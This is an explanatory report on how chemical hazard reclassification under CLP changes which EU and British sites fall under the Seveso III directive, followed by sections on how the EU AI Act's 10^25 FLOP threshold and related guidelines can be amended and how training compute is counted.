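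The Health and Safety Executive commissioned ORC International, a research agency, to survey every site that the British regulations covered. The questionnaire asked for tonnages of the substances that an earlier study had identified as likely to change class. It also asked about any other substances that the old system classed as very toxic, toxic or harmful. Sites had to attach a safety data sheet, the supplier's document on a chemical's hazards, for each substance. About 1,650 sheets arrived on paper.

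Wilday and colleagues used the toxicity figures in these sheets to place each substance in a new category. Where a sheet left out the physical state, they worked out the category for each possible state. The sheets rarely had enough data to classify mixtures with confidence.

The researchers then divided each tonnage by the qualifying quantity under Seveso II and under each option, and considered all of a site's substances together. They had enough information to judge whether 188 sites would change status, allowing for gaps in the data and for any flammable or environmentally hazardous stock that would decide the tier anyway. They gave no change a probability of 0, a possible change 0.1, a probable change 0.6 and a definite change 1. They then scaled the results up to the 940 sites covered at the time.

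Each site in the sample therefore represented five sites. A site with a "definite" change added five sites to the national estimate and one with a "possible" change added half a site, which is why the estimates below include fractions.

| Option | Entries | Exits | Net change | Lower to upper tier | Upper to lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E* | 43.6 | 18.5 | +25.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| E | 33.3 | 18.5 | +14.8 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
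| X | 31.5 | 18.5 | +13.0 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Y* | 31.5 | 10.5 | +21.0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Y | 10.3 | 10.0 | +0.3 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Simple | 0 | 22.0 | −22.0 | 0 | 9.1 |

Option Y has the smallest net change, a third of a site, but about 20 sites would enter or leave the regime and another 14 would change tier. The entries for Y* look like a mistake. They show it bringing in three times as many sites as Y, which is not possible because Y* covered Category 3 only for gases, while Y covered it for both gases and swallowing.

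For option E, the British estimate was a net gain of 1.6% in covered sites, against the Commission's net loss of 4.2%. The British estimate of sites leaving coverage was about 2%, half the Commission's rate. One likely reason is that many sites held other substances that kept them under the law. The British estimate of sites entering coverage was 3.5%, far above the Commission's 0.1%, but it came from the weakest part of the study.

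Skin contact was the only difference between E and E*. In both forecasts, removing it from the law released only ten more sites across the EU and none in Britain. Its main effect was to keep out new sites, about 211 by the Commission's estimate.

### Sites outside the regulator's records

The survey went only to sites that the law already covered. Regulators have addresses, inventories and inspection reports for those sites, so they can estimate fairly well how many will leave its scope. They have no such records for a warehouse whose chemicals the law has never covered.

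Wilday and colleagues estimated the number of newly covered sites in two ways. For the estimate they called crude, they counted the sites already in the upper tier that newly included substances would otherwise have moved there, and assumed that an equal number of sites outside the law would enter it. There is no obvious reason why the two numbers should match. For the other estimate, they listed substances likely to come into scope, searched the internet for their industrial uses, and had an experienced safety engineer judge how many sites each substance would bring in. A second engineer reviewed the result.

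For option E*, the two methods produced similar figures, 44 and 50. For option E, the crude method produced 33 new sites, while the engineer estimated ten. Using the engineer's figure changes option E's predicted net gain of 15 sites to a net loss of eight or nine.

Peer review probably made the total too low, because it covered only the substances that the team had flagged as changing status. A toxicologist at the Health and Safety Executive removed more than half of them, largely because the safety data sheets were so poor. After the legislators had agreed the final text, the team also checked the flagged substances, but not the others, against the European Chemicals Agency's inventory of classifications. These checks made the remaining items on the list more reliable, but they could not find substances that the team might have missed because of bad data.

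The researchers therefore published two estimates for the final text. The lower one uses the reviewed list and allows for the new named substances. The upper one keeps the substances that the later check against classification records removed. The government's final impact assessment of October 2014 revised both estimates and added the effects of the new rules on bleach and spray cans. It is annexed to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (Northern Ireland)* (2015).

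| Movement | Wilday, lower | Wilday, upper | October 2014, estimate A | October 2014, estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1.5 | 25.5 | 5 to 6 | 17 |
| Exits | 15.4 | 21.5 | 24 | 30 |
| Net change | −13.9 | +4 | −18 | −13 |
| Lower to upper tier | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Upper to lower tier | 10.9 | 19.9 | 12 | 21 |
| All sites affected | 28 | 74 | 42 | 76 |

In the upper estimate by Wilday and colleagues, 47 sites enter or leave and 27 more change tier. Those 74 sites are 8% of the sites covered, but the total grows by only four, or 0.4%. Their lower estimate of 1.5 sites entering is hardly a measurement, since three sites with a "possible" change would be enough to produce it.

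The usual summary of this study gives a net change between −14 and +4. This also understates the uncertainty, because it pairs the low estimate of entries with the low estimate of exits, and the high with the high. The opposite pairings are equally possible and give a range from a loss of 20 sites to a gain of ten. The engineer's upper estimate of new sites was again only ten. Using it in place of 25.5 turns the gain of four into a loss of 11 or 12, close to the October 2014 figures.

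The October assessment could not count all the sites affected. Operators just below the old thresholds also had to check their inventories, but according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment's annex, "these sites are not known to HSE and will remain unknown to us". Substances in pipelines were another gap, because they would now count even on sites that stored nothing else covered by the law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expected the effect to be small and decided that further research would be disproportionate.

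The sites that were hardest to find faced the highest costs. A new lower-tier site could expect to pay £15,000 to £23,000 at the start and £9,000 to £11,000 a year afterwards, and a new upper-tier site £100,000 to £135,000 at the start and £24,000 to £29,000 a year afterwards. According to the assessment, the changes of status would save British industry about £1.4 million overall over ten years. On estimate B, the 25 sites that enter or move up would pay £3.9 million, and the 51 that leave or move down would save £4.7 million.

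The Commission had no data on vapours and the British team had none on sites outside the regime, so both forecasts are more likely to have missed sites entering than sites leaving. A net loss was still plausible, but probably a smaller one than the 405 sites the Commission forecast.

### Site counts before and after June 2015

The European Commission planned to monitor the realignment by tracking the number of sites in each tier, their activities and main substances, and any exemptions granted. Its latest count is in the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022. The table compares this count with 2010 figures. The 2010 upper-tier share is inferred from percentages in the impact assessment, and the 2018 total including the United Kingdom adds back a difference given in a footnote.

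| Year | Countries | Sites | Upper-tier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 27 members, with the UK | about 10,000 | about 46% |
| 2018 | 28 members, with the UK | 11,776 | n/a |
| 2018 | 27 members, without the UK | 10,836 | 43% |
| 2022 | 27 members, without the UK | 11,059 | 43% |

The total number of EU sites rose by well over a thousand between 2010 and 2018, although the Commission's forecast for option E implied a loss of about 400. The forecast covered only the change of classes, so the rise does not refute it. The total was also affected by Croatia joining the EU in 2013 and by companies opening, closing and expanding plants throughout the period. Germany has 34% of the sites, so a 5% change in the number of German sites would change the EU total by nearly 190, about as much as the net effect predicted for E*.

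The shares of the two tiers are no more helpful. The upper tier's share seems to have fallen by about three percentage points, whereas the Commission's forecast implied almost no change and the British forecast implied a fall of about half a point. Most of the fall therefore probably has causes other than the realignment, such as growth in smaller storage sites. Countries began reporting lower-tier sites only from the 2009–2011 period, so there is little earlier trend to compare it with.

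After 2018 the number of sites in the same 27 countries rose slowly. The European Commission gives the increase as 168, but its own totals differ by 223. That 55-site discrepancy is larger than the turnover of sites that Wilday and colleagues predicted for all of Britain. The number has since stayed at around 11,000, according to *Seveso disaster’s legacy persists as EU vows tougher safety rules*, which The Brussels Times published in July 2026 for the accident's fiftieth anniversary.

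Britain allows a closer comparison. It had 947 sites in the summer of 2014, 596 in the lower tier and 351 in the upper. The Commission's 2018 totals imply about 940 for the United Kingdom, or about 885 if the increase of 168 is correct. A small fall would fit the October 2014 forecast, but a few plant closures could also explain it, and the later number also includes Northern Ireland. The register had around 1,100 sites when ORC International sent out its questionnaire, a few years before the new law applied. The drop of about 150 from then to 2014 is about ten times the net effect the government expected from the realignment, though some of it may reflect differences in which sites each figure includes.

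Even a perfect count of covered sites could not show how many had entered or left, because it does not record which sites are covered. If 30 sites left and 30 others entered, the total would be unchanged. Nor could a count show whether a site entered because of the new classes, because its operator bought more chemicals, or because regulators later reclassified its substance.

National authorities are better placed to find out. Most operators had to notify them again under the new classes, so an authority could match the old list of sites with the new one and ask why each site had appeared, disappeared or changed tier. The British government set June 2020 as the date for reviewing its regulations. A review that matched the lists could test the forecasts for exits and tier changes fairly well, but it would miss any newly covered operator that had not realised it needed to notify.

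## What happens when a substance is reclassified later?

Individual substances have continued to change class since the switch to CLP, and each change carries over to Seveso III without any amendment to the Directive. Reclassifying one substance can bring more sites under the rules than the switch itself. In 2013 a scientific committee recommended a new toxicity class for nitric acid. Wilday and colleagues reported information from trade associations and chemical companies suggesting that this could bring 40 to 80 British sites under the rules for the first time, equal to 4% to 9% of the number then covered. Their highest estimate for the switch to CLP was about 25 new sites.

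### How CLP changes a substance's class

Annex VI of CLP lists the harmonised classifications that every supplier in the EU must use. To change an entry, a national authority, or in some cases a company, sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier with the proposed classification and supporting studies. ECHA publishes the dossier for comment, and its Committee for Risk Assessment then adopts a non-binding opinion. If the Commission accepts the opinion, it amends Annex VI by delegated act, usually for a batch of substances at once. The EU calls these amendments adaptations to technical progress and numbers them in order.

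The new class usually becomes compulsory well over a year after publication, to give suppliers time to relabel their products and sell old stock. From then on, any site that holds enough of the substance may come under Seveso III, leave it or change tier. *FAQs by Regulation*, from the British regulator HSE, classes sites that come in or change tier this way as "other establishments", which have extra time to prepare their documents.

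Nobody weighs the consequences under Seveso III when a substance is being reclassified. During a 2017 consultation on lead, the Austrian aluminium company AMAG raised the effect that a new class would have under Seveso III on recycled aluminium and scrap, which contain some lead. In the exchange, which ECHA published, the authority that had submitted the dossier replied that socio-economic aspects were not relevant to hazard classification because they do not change how toxic a substance is. The reply is sound as toxicology, but it means that a substance can change class without anyone asking whether its new tonnage threshold is suitable.

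The old system worked much the same way. On 31 October 2005, chromium trioxide, which metal finishers use in plating baths, moved from toxic to very toxic, and its thresholds fell from 50 and 200 tonnes to 5 and 20 tonnes. HSE's *COMAH Application at surface treatment sites* says that officials, including some at European level, were still arguing about how to classify the baths themselves.

### Classifications that companies make themselves

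The harmonised list covers only some substances, and often only some of their hazards. Suppliers must classify the rest themselves. They report the results to ECHA's inventory and include them in the safety data sheets. Seveso III gives these classifications the same effect as harmonised ones.

In *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 23 du CLP concernant la classification des substances*, a report for the French risk institute INERIS, Duffort (2026) lists the EU's priorities for harmonised classification as mainly pesticides, biocides and long-term hazards such as cancer and hormone disruption. For an ordinary industrial chemical, the EU may never harmonise the classification of the hazards that Seveso III depends on, such as fire and poisoning from a single exposure. Duffort therefore tells operators to use the data sheet to determine their thresholds, because a harmonised entry is only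 the minimum that the sheet must contain.

For example, the new harmonised entry for nitrous oxide covers harm to fertility and unborn children, drowsiness, nerve damage from repeated exposure and damage to the ozone layer, none of which has a Seveso threshold. But the gas also intensifies fires, so suppliers generally classify it as an oxidising gas, for which the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes. An operator with 60 tonnes who read only the harmonised entry would wrongly conclude that Seveso did not apply to the site.

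Suppliers sometimes classify the same substance differently. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)748* (2022) reports that ECHA's inventory contains many wrong, outdated or conflicting classifications, and that almost 60% of companies have several notified classifications for a single substance. The supplier's sheet may also no longer apply when operators make their own mixtures, for instance by diluting a raw material or treating wastewater. A British conference paper, *COMAH 2015 practical classification of mixtures on COMAH establishments*, notes that suitable data can be hard to find and that applying ECHA's guidance often takes expert judgement.

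When a company reclassifies a substance on its own, no committee reviews the change and it has no official starting date. The operator may learn of it only from a revised safety data sheet.

### Nitric acid, 2012 to 2022

Long before 2012, nitric acid had a harmonised classification as a corrosive and, at 65% strength or more, as an oxidising liquid. Corrosives have no Seveso threshold, so under that classification no amount of 60% acid would bring a site under the directive. In 2012 Germany proposed also classifying nitric acid as acutely toxic by inhalation (Category 1). ECHA's committee agreed on 31 May 2013 in its *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of nitric acid* (2013).

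The evidence came from two studies of highly concentrated acid, as ECHA later recounted, but most users buy the acid diluted. CLP has a formula for estimating the toxicity of a mixture from that of its ingredients. With one toxic ingredient in water it reduces to

T(solution) = T(acid) / c,

where T is the lethal concentration in air and c is the share of acid in the solution. The class boundaries that Wilday and colleagues give for diluted acid correspond to a T of 0.2 mg/l for the pure acid. A 60% solution then has a T of 0.33 mg/l, which is under the 0.5 mg/l ceiling for Category 1. Even 2% acid comes out at 10 mg/l, just inside Category 3.

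Many sites use diluted nitric acid. Three quarters of the acid goes into fertiliser, but dairies and large farms also clean equipment with it, steelmakers remove scale with it, and chip makers and the nuclear industry use it. Wilday and colleagues expected most of the 40 to 80 new sites to enter the lower tier and about a tenth to enter the upper tier directly. They also expected about 20 existing sites to move from the lower tier to the upper tier.

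Wilday and colleagues doubted that diluted nitric acid should be treated as a major hazard. The formula assumes that toxicity falls in proportion to concentration, but the amount of vapour falls much faster. At 20 °C, 98% fuming acid has a vapour pressure of 8,300 pascals, compared with 390 for a 68% solution. The concentration drops by less than a third, while the pressure drops by a factor of about 21. An undisturbed pool of 68% acid should therefore not produce a large toxic cloud. A big leak still might, because acid of that strength reacts with water and with the material of the containment basin, giving off heat and poisonous nitrogen oxides. Wilday and colleagues concluded that acid of 67% or less might not belong among major hazards, but that this needed more rigorous testing.

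The opinion went to the Commission for the seventh adaptation, which appeared in July 2015, but Category 1 did not become law for ordinary acid. In March 2017 Germany's chemicals authority, BAuA, tried again with its *Proposal for Harmonised Classification and Labelling* (2017), which split the entry at 70%. The committee gave its opinion on the weaker acid on 8 June 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1182* (2020), the fifteenth adaptation, then put acid of up to 70% in Category 3, with a toxicity estimate of 2.65 mg/l, and acid above 70% in Category 1. Both classes have applied since 1 March 2022, according to RIVM (2023), the Dutch public health institute.

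Nearly all commercial grades fall in the milder class, because ordinary distillation cannot produce acid stronger than about 67% and RIVM puts commercial grades at 56% to 68%. The new entry has no lower concentration limit for toxicity. If the estimate of 2.65 mg/l is used in the same formula, solutions weaker than 26.5% exceed the 10 mg/l ceiling of Category 3 and drop out of Seveso III.

| Strength of acid | Thresholds under the 2013 opinion (tonnes) | Thresholds since March 2022 (tonnes) |
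|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
| 40% to 70% | 5 / 20 | 50 / 200 |
| 26.5% to 40% | 50 / 200 | 50 / 200 |
| 2% to 26.5% | 50 / 200 | None |
| Below 2% | None | None |

Operators count the whole weight of a solution, including the water. A site with 30 tonnes of 60% acid and nothing else would therefore have had three different results.

| Basis | Class | Share of lower-tier quantity | Share of upper-tier quantity | Status |
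|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised entry before March 2022 | None that counts | 0 | 0 | Outside |
| 2013 opinion | Category 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Upper tier |
| Harmonised entry since March 2022 | Category 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | Outside |

The site is outside the directive again, but it is closer to the lower tier than before. If the operator added 25 tonnes of another poison with a 50-tonne threshold, the ratios would add up to 1.1 and the site would be in the lower tier.

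In practice, the answer before 2022 also depended on the supplier. The old entry had no toxicity class, so each supplier had to decide whether the evidence called for one. A 2017 data sheet from a British manufacturer, CF Industries' *Nitric Acid 26% < Concentration < 65%*, lists the acid in Category 1, four years after the committee's opinion and three years before the Commission acted. In ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*, one notification puts nitric acid in Category 3 and another in Category 2. Categories 2 and 3 have the same thresholds, but Category 1 would have put the site with 30 tonnes in the upper tier. The harmonised entry now sets the class for new sheets, such as Fertiberia's *Nitric Acid 60%* (2024), which lists Category 3.

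The estimate of 40 to 80 new British sites is out of date, since a site with between 5 and 50 tonnes of ordinary acid is now outside the rules unless it holds other dangerous substances. The ten years between dossier and application helped somewhat, because an immediate change in 2013 would have brought dozens of sites under the rules, and many of them would have left again in 2022 after paying for their notifications and safety reports.

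### Multipliers for very toxic ingredients

CLP has a different rule for mixtures that harm aquatic life. It gives each highly toxic ingredient a multiplier, called an M-factor, which rises tenfold each time the lethal concentration falls tenfold. A mixture belongs in the most severe aquatic category if the concentrations of its ingredients in that category, each multiplied by the ingredient's M-factor, add up to 25% or more. Seveso III's thresholds for this category are 100 and 200 tonnes. The first two columns below come from Wilday and colleagues, and the last follows from the 25% rule.

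| Lethal concentration of the ingredient (mg/l) | M-factor | Share of the mixture that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.25% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.025% |

According to Duffort, two insecticides extracted from chrysanthemum flowers will have an M-factor of 1,000 for short-term toxicity from February 2027. At that level, 25 kilograms of extract mixed evenly into 100 tonnes of product is enough for a lower-tier site. A warehouse holding only 49 tonnes of the pure extract would not be covered, because the threshold for the extract itself is 50 tonnes. The M-factor only helps to classify mixtures and does not lower the threshold for the pure substance. A site can therefore come under the law with much less extract if the extract is diluted.

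Metals raise a further difficulty, because a solid block of alloy may release very little into water. According to European Aluminium's *Tracing The Path* (2024), an alloy reaches the severe category when it contains 2.5% of an ingredient with an M-factor of 10, and a site holding 100 tonnes of that alloy becomes lower tier. A laboratory test of how much metal dissolves can refine the classification, so a manufacturer that pays for the test may find that its stock does not count toward the threshold.

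Toxicity to people has no multipliers, but a new toxicity estimate can also change the threshold for a mixture. The fungicide captan will keep its own thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes when its new harmonised estimate applies in 2027. Until then, a supplier without better data can use CLP's default estimate of 0.5 mg/l for a Category 3 dust. By the formula used for nitric acid, a powder with 30% captan then has a value of 1.67 mg/l. That makes it too weakly toxic for Seveso's toxicity entries, so only the aquatic threshold of 100 tonnes applies. The new estimate of 0.22 mg/l gives the powder a value of 0.73 mg/l, which puts it in Category 3 and lowers its threshold to 50 tonnes. A depot with 60 tonnes of the powder would then enter the lower tier.

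### The 23rd adaptation

Duffort's report is the latest in a series that INERIS began in 2013 on how each adaptation of CLP changes Seveso coverage. The 23rd adaptation, published on 20 June 2025, applies from 1 February 2027. It adds 22 entries and replaces ten. Eight of the additions have at least one hazard that counts under Seveso III. Of the ten replacements, one brings a substance into the Directive's scope, one removes a substance from it, and three lower the thresholds. Three others, including the entry for captan, change only the treatment of mixtures, and two have no effect.

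| Substance | Main use | Thresholds before (tonnes) | Thresholds from February 2027 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isophorone diisocyanate | Coatings, plastics | 50 / 200 | 5 / 20 |
| 1,1-Dichloroethylene | Plastics, rubber | 10 / 50 | 5 / 20 |
| Folpet | Fungicide | 100 / 200 | 50 / 200 |
| Clopyralid | Herbicide | None | 100 / 200 |
| Tetraphosphorus trisulphide | Matches | 100 / 200 | None |
| Ozone | Disinfection, water treatment | No entry | 5 / 20 |
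| DBDCB | Preservative | No entry | 50 / 200 |
| Methylisothiazolinone hydrochloride | Preservative | No entry | 50 / 200 |
| Chrysanthemum extracts (two entries) | Insecticide | No entry | 50 / 200 |
| Bixlozone | Herbicide | No entry | 100 / 200 |
| Dinotefuran | Insecticide | No entry | 100 / 200 |
| 2,3-Epoxypropyl o-tolyl ether | Adhesives, coatings | In a group entry | 200 / 500 |

Isophorone diisocyanate probably matters most. Companies register between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of it a year in the EU, more than any other substance in the table for which Duffort gives a figure. It moves from Category 3 to Category 1, so a warehouse holding 30 tonnes goes from 0.6 times the lower-tier threshold to 1.5 times the upper-tier threshold. Some very toxic substances went the other way in 2015. If the warehouse comes under Seveso III only because of the new class, its operator has until 1 February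 2028 to notify the authority and until 1 February 2029 to send a safety report.

Tetraphosphorus trisulphide no longer falls under the Directive, even though its new entry still lists fire hazards. The old entry classified it as toxic to aquatic life and as giving off flammable gas in water. The new entry drops both hazards. It still classifies the substance as a flammable solid, now in the more severe category, and adds that it can heat up by itself in air. Annex I lists neither flammable solids nor self-heating substances, so the Directive sets no tonnage threshold for the fire hazards in the new entry.

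The table probably overstates how many sites will change status. The old toxicity classes of isophorone diisocyanate, 1,1-dichloroethylene, folpet and captan carried an asterisk, which marks a minimum classification. Under CLP, the asterisk appears mainly where an old class overlapped two new ones and officials could not tell which one a substance belonged in. Suppliers with data pointing to the more severe class already had to use that class. Some operators will therefore have been applying the stricter thresholds for years, and the change in February 2027 will not affect them. The table probably overstates the effect of the new entries too. Ozone, for example, was already a poisonous gas before it had a harmonised class, and few users will ever have 5 tonnes on site because they generally produce it where they need it.

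There is no forecast of how many sites will enter or leave. Duffort reports annual tonnages for the whole EU but gives no figures for most of the pesticides. EU totals do not show whether a substance is held at a few large plants or in small lots at hundreds of warehouses, and that distribution determines how many sites cross a threshold.

Great Britain no longer adopts these adaptations automatically. Since leaving the EU's chemicals regime at the end of 2020, it has kept its own list of mandatory classifications under a British version of CLP. British and EU classifications still agree on the toxicity of nitric acid at common strengths. Univar Solutions' *NITRIC ACID 65 -69% SOL* (2025), a British data sheet, gives Category 3 under the British rules. The classifications could diverge for isophorone diisocyanate. A warehouse in Rotterdam with 30 tonnes will be in the upper tier next February,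 but one in Hull will change status only if Britain adopts the new class or the supplier applies it based on its own evidence. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's list.

### New and subdivided classes

The dynamic reference to CLP works only through the hazard categories that Annex I names. If the EU changed CLP's criteria for one of those categories, the thresholds for every affected substance could change. But Annex I sets no threshold tonnage for a hazard class that did not exist when legislators wrote the Annex.

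CLP has recently gained several such classes, for substances that disrupt hormones, persist in the environment and build up in living things, or persist and travel easily through water. Annex I includes none of these classes, so Seveso III does not cover a substance that belongs only to them, whatever the quantity. It does cover many persistent pollutants, because they are also toxic to aquatic life.

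The omission is mostly sensible, because hormone disruptors cause harm over months or years of exposure, while Seveso III deals with sudden accidents. It is harder to defend for persistent substances that move easily through water. A single large spill could contaminate a town's wells for decades without killing any fish, yet the operator of a site holding 10,000 tonnes of such a substance would have no duties under the Directive if the substance had no other relevant hazard. Parliament and the Council would have to amend Annex I to cover these substances.

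Splitting an existing category should cause less trouble. In 2019 the EU split CLP's Category 1 for flammable gases into 1A and 1B. Annex I still refers to "Category 1 or 2", and the natural reading is that 1A and 1B both remain in Category 1, with thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes. The same amendment created a separate class for desensitised explosives, which manufacturers wet or dilute to make them less likely to explode. A product that moved from the explosives named in Annex I to this class could lose its threshold. Annex I reduces this risk by also covering substances that show explosive properties in a standard laboratory test, whatever their class. Most other hazards have no similar provision, so a future reorganisation of CLP could leave gaps that only a legislative amendment would close.

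### Excluding a substance under Article 4

Article 4 of Seveso III provides a remedy for substances that are classified as dangerous but cannot cause a major accident, though the test is demanding. The Commission must assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release that could create a major accident, under both normal conditions and reasonably foreseeable abnormal ones, such as a fire.

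The assessment must be based on at least one of three characteristics: the substance's physical form, properties such as vapour pressure that affect how it spreads, and, for mixtures, the maximum concentration. The Commission should also consider containers and packaging where appropriate. A government that thinks a substance qualifies for exclusion must notify the Commission and supply the data, and the Commission must then assess the substance. If the Commission agrees, it has to propose legislation to exclude the substance, because only Parliament and the Council can change the Directive's scope.

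Wilday and colleagues suggested nitric acid solutions as a test case for Article 4. A 5% cleaning fluid might well have qualified for exclusion. The case for 60% acid looks weak, since their own paper describes how a large leak of concentrated acid could react with its surroundings and threaten people beyond the fence. Such an accident may be rare, but Article 4 requires it to be impossible in practice. Article 4 also allows only full exclusion, so it could not be used to raise the acid's threshold from 5 tonnes to 50, the change that was needed and that the new CLP entry eventually made.

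The Commission did prepare to use the article. According to EU Monitor's *Seveso expert group (Seveso)*, it discussed a method with national experts on 1 February 2013. It then commissioned a study from the consultancy AMEC, with INERIS and another partner. The results came in December 2014 and included AMEC's *Methods for assessing environmental consequences* (2014) and *Guidance on how to consider additional elements* (2014).

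There is little evidence of what followed. The European Commission's 2025 report on the Directive, which covers 2019 to 2022, does not mention Article 4. No government seems to have announced a notification, though a government could have made one without publicity. An exclusion would be easier to find because it would require an amendment to the Directive, and no such amendment appears to exist.

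## How can the EU AI Act's compute threshold be changed, and has it been?

The European Commission can change the figure of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, but there is no sign that it has done so. The text of Article 51 on the Commission's website, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the number that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. The Commission has nevertheless had a good deal of influence over which models the Act covers through its guidelines, which explain which models it treats as general-purpose and which computations it adds to the total. Parliament and the Council cannot veto these guidelines.

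### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". In EU legislation "shall" creates an obligation, so the Commission must make a change if one is necessary, but the article leaves the Commission to judge when that is. It sets no deadline, no review interval and no test of how outdated a threshold must be before a change becomes necessary.

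The compute threshold comes with a duty but no deadline, which leaves the Commission room to delay without clearly breaking that duty. By comparison, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlapping duties for some high-risk systems by 2 August 2027, so a failure to do so would be obvious. The same law "empowers" the Commission to update a list of types of AI system but doesn't require it to, so the Commission could leave the list unchanged indefinitely.

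Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, suggests a duty to change the threshold, which it says "should be adjusted over time". The Commission tends to describe this as an option. Its guidelines say that it is "empowered" to adjust the thresholds, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that it "may update" them. Under the article, however, the Commission could not lawfully keep the threshold at 10^25 if it concluded that this number no longer reflected the state of the art. It therefore has a reason not to announce such a conclusion before it has a replacement ready.

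Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it in response, and experts disagree.

A delegated act could also widen coverage without changing the 10^25 threshold. At present, only a compute threshold can oblige a provider to notify the Commission, but the guidelines imply that a delegated act could add another trigger, such as a score on a named benchmark. The Commission's power to drop compute altogether is more doubtful. It can amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks, but the legislators chose compute as the basis of the presumption, so replacing it would probably take a new law.

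### From draft to new number

Article 97 sets out the procedure, which is much the same for most delegated acts. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state, who can advise but cannot block the act. Under Recital 111, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should also consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold. The Commission then adopts the act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council.

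The delegated act enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend the period by three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission early that they will not object. They can reject the new threshold but cannot replace it with their own.

Suppose the Commission notified Parliament and the Council on 1 December 2026 of an act raising the threshold to 10^26. If neither objected, the new threshold would apply from about 1 March 2027, or from about 1 June if either asked for more time. The Commission might want a new threshold in force by 2 August 2027, when providers of models released before August 2025 must begin to comply. To be sure of that, it would have to send the act by about 2 February 2027.

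The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, by about the start of May 2029.

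Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after the decision appears in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date set in the decision, and does not undo acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and only new legislation could lower it. If Parliament disliked the new threshold, it would therefore do better to object during the first few months.

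### The guidelines' line for general-purpose models

Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so the definition of "general-purpose" also limits who has the heavier duties. The Act's definition contains no number, but the Commission supplied one in its guidelines and changed it by a factor of ten between the draft and the final text.

The draft guidelines set the line at 10^22 FLOP, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and presented a version to the member states on 30 June. The final guidelines, published on 18 July, less than three months after the consultation opened, raised the line to 10^23. Training a model with a billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The provider of such a model would probably have had the duties for general-purpose models under the draft guidelines,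 but probably does not under the final ones.

The European Commission explained the change in a footnote. It wanted a figure typical of models with about a billion parameters, because recital 98 says that models of at least that size, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Several of the example models behind the draft had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

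The final guidelines instead list eight unnamed models, all trained with more than 10^22 FLOP and seven with more than 10^23. The exception, at 7.5 × 10^22, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, the most of the eight. A language model with only 600 million parameters exceeds 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. An image model is listed at 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission had to assume that the chips ran at 50% of peak speed. At 45%, the estimate would be just below 10^23.

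These oddities matter less than they would under a strict threshold, because the figure is only indicative: a narrow model above it may not qualify, and an unusually versatile one below it can. The sample suggests that 10^23 is a reasonable translation of "a billion parameters and a lot of data", though any number between about 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 would have been about as defensible.

For a large language model, moving this line hardly affects the systemic-risk rules, because a model trained with nearly 10^25 FLOP is far above the line in either version. The criterion's other half, the list of outputs a model must be able to generate, can matter more. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would normally fall outside the definition, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities would not apply. If the Commission added physical simulation to the list, such a model might face the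 heaviest duties without any change to the compute threshold.

The guidelines also set a separate compute threshold for companies that modify a model with high-impact capabilities. A company whose modification reaches this threshold must notify the Commission as if it had crossed the threshold in Article 51. Parliament and the Council never voted on this figure and had no formal chance to object to it, but it also carries less legal weight because the guidelines are not binding.

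### Which computations count

An annex to the guidelines explains how to estimate training compute. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the annex gives examples of what to include and leave out. It does not mention reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts problems many times and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. A model could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on whether its provider counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

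Training a model on a token takes about six operations per parameter, compared with about two for generating one, because training also involves working backwards from the model's errors to adjust its parameters. The 6 in the guidelines' formula is this count for training.

A developer might first train a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes 8 trillion tokens of attempts, a separate reward model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the best 2 trillion tokens.

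| Computation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, 13 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training on the best attempts, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing all the attempts, 8 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 | Probably |
| Training the reward model | 0.5 × 10^24 | No |

Counting the compute used to generate the attempts raises the total from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, so the provider must notify the Commission.

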